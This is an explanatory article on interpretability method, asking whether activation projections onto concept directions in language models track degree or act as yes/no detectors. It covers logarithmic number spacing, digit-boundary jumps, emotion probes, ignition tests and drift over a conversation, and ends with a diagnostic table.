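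*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses two-class labels for politics, arguing that vote scores carry no information about how partisans talk. Tam trained a probe to tell Republican from Democratic authors using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.945, compared with 0.715 for difference of means. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but it could also arise with a single dimension, because plain difference of means ignores how activations scatter.

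A tweet can fall near the middle of Tam's scale because it contains little evidence of its author's party, even if the author is far from moderate. Tam's example of a tweet with no partisan signal is "Happy Festivus", which Rand Paul, one of the most conservative senators by voting record, posts every December. Tam notes that the probe places ambiguous cases near the boundary between the parties. Since the dataset identifies each tweet's author, a researcher could average the projections of each member's political tweets and correlate the averages with vote scores within each party. A clear correlation would show that a direction trained only on party labels also carries information about degree.

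A more direct test would leave out politicians and vary only how left-wing or right-wing a statement is. "The top rate of income tax should be {X}%" becomes more left-wing as X rises from 20 to 90, while "The government should cut the top rate of income tax by {X} points" becomes more right-wing as X rises from 1 to 20. On a scale where conservative is positive, a projection that tracks political degree should fall across the first series and rise across the second. The statements name no person, party or state that could affect the projection, and people could rate each statement to check that both series are in the right order.

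## When does a projection act like a yes/no detector?

There is little direct evidence that projections onto concept directions act like yes/no detectors. In one experiment, a model's activations switched sharply from one word to another as researchers blended the two, but the blending changed the concept, not its intensity. Other studies have found flattening or jumps, mostly in the distances between activations for numbers. The best-documented problem with projections themselves is that a statement's projection onto the same direction can change as a conversation goes on.

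### Logarithmic responses to quantity

Weber's law, from nineteenth-century psychology, holds that the smallest change people can notice is a fixed share of the starting amount:

ΔS / S = k

If k is 0.2, someone can barely tell 100 from 120, or 1,000 from 1,200. A scale that gives every just-noticeable change the same length is therefore logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount. The table applies this to painkiller doses, with both responses scaled from 0 at 500 mg to 10 at 8,000 mg.

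| Dose (mg) | Linear response | Logarithmic response |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 10 |

If a projection rises with the logarithm of the dose, a quarter of its rise comes between 500 and 1,000 mg, which is only a fifteenth of the range of doses. Three-quarters comes by 4,000 mg, the usual daily limit, where a projection that followed danger should still be low. A logarithmic rise in the "afraid" projection would therefore be a reason to suspect that it followed the number rather than the danger.

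The apparent shape also depends on how the researcher spaces the doses. If each dose is double the last, a logarithmic response plotted by level is a straight line. With five doses at equal intervals of 1,875 mg, the same response gives 0, 5.6, 7.7, 9.0 and 10, which looks like strong compression. For sentiment or fear, which have no natural unit, the rating scale determines the spacing.

Cacioli found that language models space quantities roughly logarithmically. The study measured the distance between the activations for every pair of quantities, then tested whether these distances grew with the difference between the quantities or between their logarithms. The logarithmic version fitted better in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity (numbers, durations and lengths) and 16 layers. For numbers, at the best layers of Llama, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation in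 distances, while the linear version explained 14 to 32%.

Comparison with a linear scale was a weak test for durations, which ran from one second to one year, because everything up to a day falls in the bottom 0.3% of that scale. The results also don't establish that the scale is logarithmic, since a power curve fitted Llama's durations better at 9 of the 16 layers. Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would give similar results.

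These findings concern the surrounding geometry, and distances alone don't determine projections. If the activations lay along a straight path with logarithmic spacing, projections onto almost any direction, even a fear direction unrelated to quantity, would rise or fall along a logarithmic curve, just as random directions show perfect trends on a single template. On a curved path, different directions could show different shapes. Cacioli checked one direction, the main axis of variation in the number activations, and projections onto it correlated with the logarithm of the number at above 0.8. But that is a direction for quantity, and the study did not test fear, harm or sentiment.

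Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the training text. In a sample of 6 million whole numbers from web pages, small numbers were far more common than large ones, and an efficient code spaces common values farther apart. If mild worry is much more common in text than terror, we would expect the top of a fear scale to be compressed for the same reason. This is speculative, because Cacioli observed the link between frequency and spacing only for numbers and did not test it by changing the frequencies.

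### Jumps where a number gains a digit

The otherwise smooth curve has breaks. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested whether activations move further when a number gains a digit. The term "categorical perception" comes from human perception, where two sounds on either side of a category boundary seem more different than two sounds equally far apart within a category.

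Cacioli tested six models from five families on two sets of numbers, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130. He compared two accounts of the distances between activations, one purely logarithmic and one that added a fixed amount whenever a pair straddled 10 or 100. In the main analysis, the second account fitted better at every layer of all six models. The distance between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers, while the distance at 15, a control where the number of digits doesn't change, was about average.

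The extra amount improved the fit far more at 100 than at 10. Cacioli attributes this to a larger change in the written form, but some of the difference may come from the choice of numbers. 20 is five times 4, but 130 is less than twice 70, so there is less for a smooth curve to fit in the second set.

There was no such jump for temperatures at about 22°C, the line between cold and hot. A familiar category is therefore not enough to cause a jump, although "hot" is vague and a sharper category might behave differently. In most of the models, numbers also gain a token when they gain a digit. But Llama has a single token for each of these numbers and still showed the jump, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens.

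This too is evidence about distances. It becomes a problem for a graded test if part of the extra move lies along the concept direction. The projection would then be roughly

projection = c + b log₂(dose) + g × (number of digits)

Suppose b is 1 and g is 3. Relative to the reading at 250 mg, the readings at 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 mg would be 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A researcher would see a step between 500 and 1,000 mg and might conclude that the model had a threshold for danger there, although both are ordinary doses. Cacioli did not test the boundary at 1,000, so the size of any jump there is a guess. A jump there could not explain why Claude's projection onto "terrified" was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, since both numbers have four digits.

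The simplest precaution is to keep the number of digits constant. Doses of 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 mg give seven levels in roughly equal ratios, all with four digits. Researchers can also write some of these doses in grams, as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a step in the projection stays at the same dose in both units, the number of digits didn't cause it. When a scale has to cross from three digits to four, it helps to include doses such as 950 and 1,050 mg. The danger barely changes between them, so any large difference in the projection must come from the way the number is written.

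On some scales, numbers gain a digit near the threshold for the concept. In Fahrenheit, this happens at 100, close to where people start to call a body temperature a fever. A jump in the projection caused by the extra digit would look just like one caused by fever. A test from 36 to 41 in Celsius avoids this problem because the number of digits before the decimal point stays the same.

### Emotion detected in the early layers

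Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, reports that models detect whether a text is emotional before they identify which emotion it involves. The labels were yes/no, but the study did not test whether the models' response was also yes/no.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a woman has set the table for two, with a photograph and a small urn across from her. The scenes covered eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation, and Keeman matched them with 96 neutral scenes. In six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, linear probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly, reaching that level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Probes for identifying the specific emotion did slightly worse, with an average AUC of 0.93 to 0.99, and peaked in later layers.

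Keeman tested the probe on 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. The probe gave the neutral scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes, so it wasn't just detecting vivid writing.

But the emotional scenes all portrayed strong emotions such as grief, rage and terror, so a graded response would separate them from the neutral scenes as well as a step would. The probabilities don't distinguish the two either, because they compress the differences between high scores. A text whose score lay halfway between the scores that give 0.04 and 0.999 would have a probability of 0.87.

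Keeman's method would suit a graded test well because it already excludes emotion words. The untouched plate could belong to a husband who is working late, has moved out or has died. The loss would become more serious while the scene and most of the wording stayed the same, and people could rate each version. If the early layers only detected whether the scene was emotional, the last two versions should score about the same in those layers.

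### A threshold for clues

The experiment that comes closest to showing a step in a language model was inspired by global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that information becomes available to the whole brain in a sudden, all-or-none event called ignition. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar workspace in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activation affects the chance that the model will say that word, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a direction. These are a kind of concept direction, but they come from effects on the output instead of from contrasting texts.

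*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (Van Rooyen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two words in varying proportions, then measured where the resulting activation lay between those of the two unmixed words. In the early layers, its position changed smoothly with the proportions. From the start of the middle layers, it switched sharply from one word to the other at a threshold.

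That is a step along a line between two activations, much like a difference-of-means direction. But a blend of "dog" and "car" isn't a weaker form of "dog", and blended input vectors don't occur in ordinary text. The experiment shows that a model can settle on one of two interpretations, not that it ignores the strength of a single concept.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, also distinguish a concept's presence in the workspace from its intensity. They expect presence to be all-or-none but allow intensity to vary once the concept is there, and they cite the emotion results in Claude as an example. At five increasing levels of the concept in the input, such a projection might read 2, 2, 8, 10 and 12. It would act as a detector at the low end and as a measure of degree above the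 threshold, so labelling it "step" or "graded" would describe only part of its behaviour.

To test for ignition, Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images at increasing contrast and looking for a threshold in the later layers. Exactly at the threshold, the readings should form two peaks, as the system tips one way or the other. The second part is needed because a steep average can come from a graded response. *The Ignition Index* (2026) gives the usual curve for the probability of ignition at stimulus strength s:

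P(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness. The curve rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.4/β, which is most of a five-level scale when β is 1 but less than half a level when β is 10, where the curve is indistinguishable from a step. A high β fitted to average projections would show that the average rises sharply, but not whether individual texts ever have intermediate projections.

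Van Rooyen has designed a version of the test for text. Each prompt has eight slots, of which 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or all 8 contain clues to an unnamed animal, food or vehicle. The rest contain facts about other things. At each layer of Qwen3.6-27B, a linear classifier learns to tell prompts with eight clues from prompts with none, and its score is the reading for prompts with numbers in between. Repeating a prompt adds no variation, so the variation has to come from changing the clues, their positions and the surrounding text. The question is whether the readings at each number of clues form one cluster that moves up gradually as clues are added, or two clusters, with a growing share of the readings in the upper one.

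Van Rooyen is keeping the language-model results for a separate report, and the data for the main test did not exist when the paper appeared. We therefore don't yet know whether the readings have two peaks. The paper does include simulations, which show one way such a test can go wrong.

Readings can mislead because some concepts need fewer clues than others. The invented readings below are on a scale from 0 to 10. Both concepts follow the smooth curve above with a β of 1, but one has its threshold at 1.5 clues and the other at 4.5.

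| Clues | Easy concept | Hard concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

If half the concepts were easy and half were hard, the readings at three clues would cluster near 8 and near 2, even though no single concept's reading jumped. Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets with graded responses and analysed them with the statistical models from a study of human hearing. The analysis wrongly found two states in 989 datasets, including 651 of the 1,000 where the thresholds differed most. A revised procedure with a separate threshold for each concept made no such errors. It also detected two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that really had them, although these were easy to classify. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, so it needs more work before it can support a firm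 conclusion.

The same mistake is possible in tests of intensity. Readings for moderately frightening stories could form two clumps because stories about snakes produce higher readings than stories about debt. Plotting each topic separately would show this.

The number of clues also measures evidence more than intensity. Eight facts about horses make it clearer that a text is about a horse, but they don't make the animal more of a horse. A threshold in van Rooyen's test would support the view that models treat the presence of a topic as all-or-none. To learn about fear, a researcher would have to vary the number of frightening details and the seriousness of each one separately.

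### Readings that change during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same reading may mean different things in different contexts. All the tests so far rely on its meaning staying the same. Unlike the work on numbers, their study directly concerns readings along a concept direction.

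Researchers built a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B from questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", and trained a probe on the answer's activation to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated the answers to new questions. But after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of reversed answers, the incorrect answers scored higher on factuality than the correct ones. An "ethics" direction reversed in the same way.

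The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give instead of which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so it had to work in both settings. They applied it during a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They reversed even though a different model had produced the conversation and Gemma was only reading it. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

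To summarise each set of questions, they subtracted the score of the incorrect answer from that of the correct one and added up the differences:

margin = Σ (score of correct answer − score of incorrect answer)

A negative margin means that the incorrect answers scored higher overall. The conversation can't have caused this just by raising every score by the same amount, because that change would have cancelled out.

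The study tested only two levels of factuality, so it doesn't show what happens to a graded scale, but it does undermine the assumption that the scale is fixed. Suppose a mildly worrying message and a terrifying one score 4 and 10 at the start of a conversation, but 7 and 9 after twenty turns. A score of 8 would be two-thirds of the way from mild to terrifying at first and only halfway later, but an operator who saw 8 both times would think nothing had changed.

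One remedy is to remeasure the scale in each context by inserting the same mild and severe reference texts at several points in a conversation and expressing other readings relative to them. Each insertion is made in a separate copy of the conversation so that it doesn't affect what follows. The reference texts have to concern the topic of the conversation, because readings on general texts could stay stable, as they did for the science questions, while readings on that topic shift.

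### Telling the causes apart

A flat stretch at the top of the scale is the hardest pattern to interpret, because the model may still distinguish the levels in a way that the projection misses. On curved surfaces of the kind that Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes for emotions in short stories, activations can keep moving after the projection has stopped rising. For any move from one level to the next,

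change in projection = distance moved × cosine of the angle between the move and the direction

A move of length 5 adds 5 to the projection if it runs along the direction, 2.5 if it is at 60 degrees to it, and nothing if it is at right angles. Researchers can therefore compare the distance between the average activations of neighbouring levels with the change in projection. If the distance stays large while the projection levels off, the activations are still moving, but mostly at right angles to the direction. If the distance shrinks too, the model is probably separating the levels less. Averages from small samples always differ a little, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the distance between the averages of two random halves of the same level.

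Each row of the table below gives one possible cause of a pattern and the result that would suggest it. More than one cause can affect the same test.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | The number gains a digit | Use another unit, or numbers with equally many digits | The step moves or disappears |
| Step | The model's reply changes, for example to a warning | Read tokens within the message as well as just before the reply | The step appears only just before the reply |
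| Step | The model treats the concept as present or absent | Plot individual readings near the threshold, one topic at a time | Two clumps within each topic |
| Compression | The response follows ratios | Space the levels by equal ratios | The curve straightens |
| Compression | The path gradually bends away from the direction | Compare distance moved with change in projection | Distances hold steady while the projection rises less and less |
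| Ceiling | The readings are probabilities | Use the scores before the S-shaped function | The scores keep rising |
| Ceiling | The path has turned at right angles to the direction | Compare distance moved with change in projection | The activations keep moving |
| Ceiling | The model barely distinguishes the top levels | Compare distance moved with a same-level baseline | The distance falls to the baseline |
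| Drift | The zero point has moved | Repeat mild and severe reference texts on the same topic | Both readings shift by the same amount |
| Drift | The scale has shrunk, stretched or reversed | Repeat mild and severe reference texts on the same topic | The gap between them changes size or sign |
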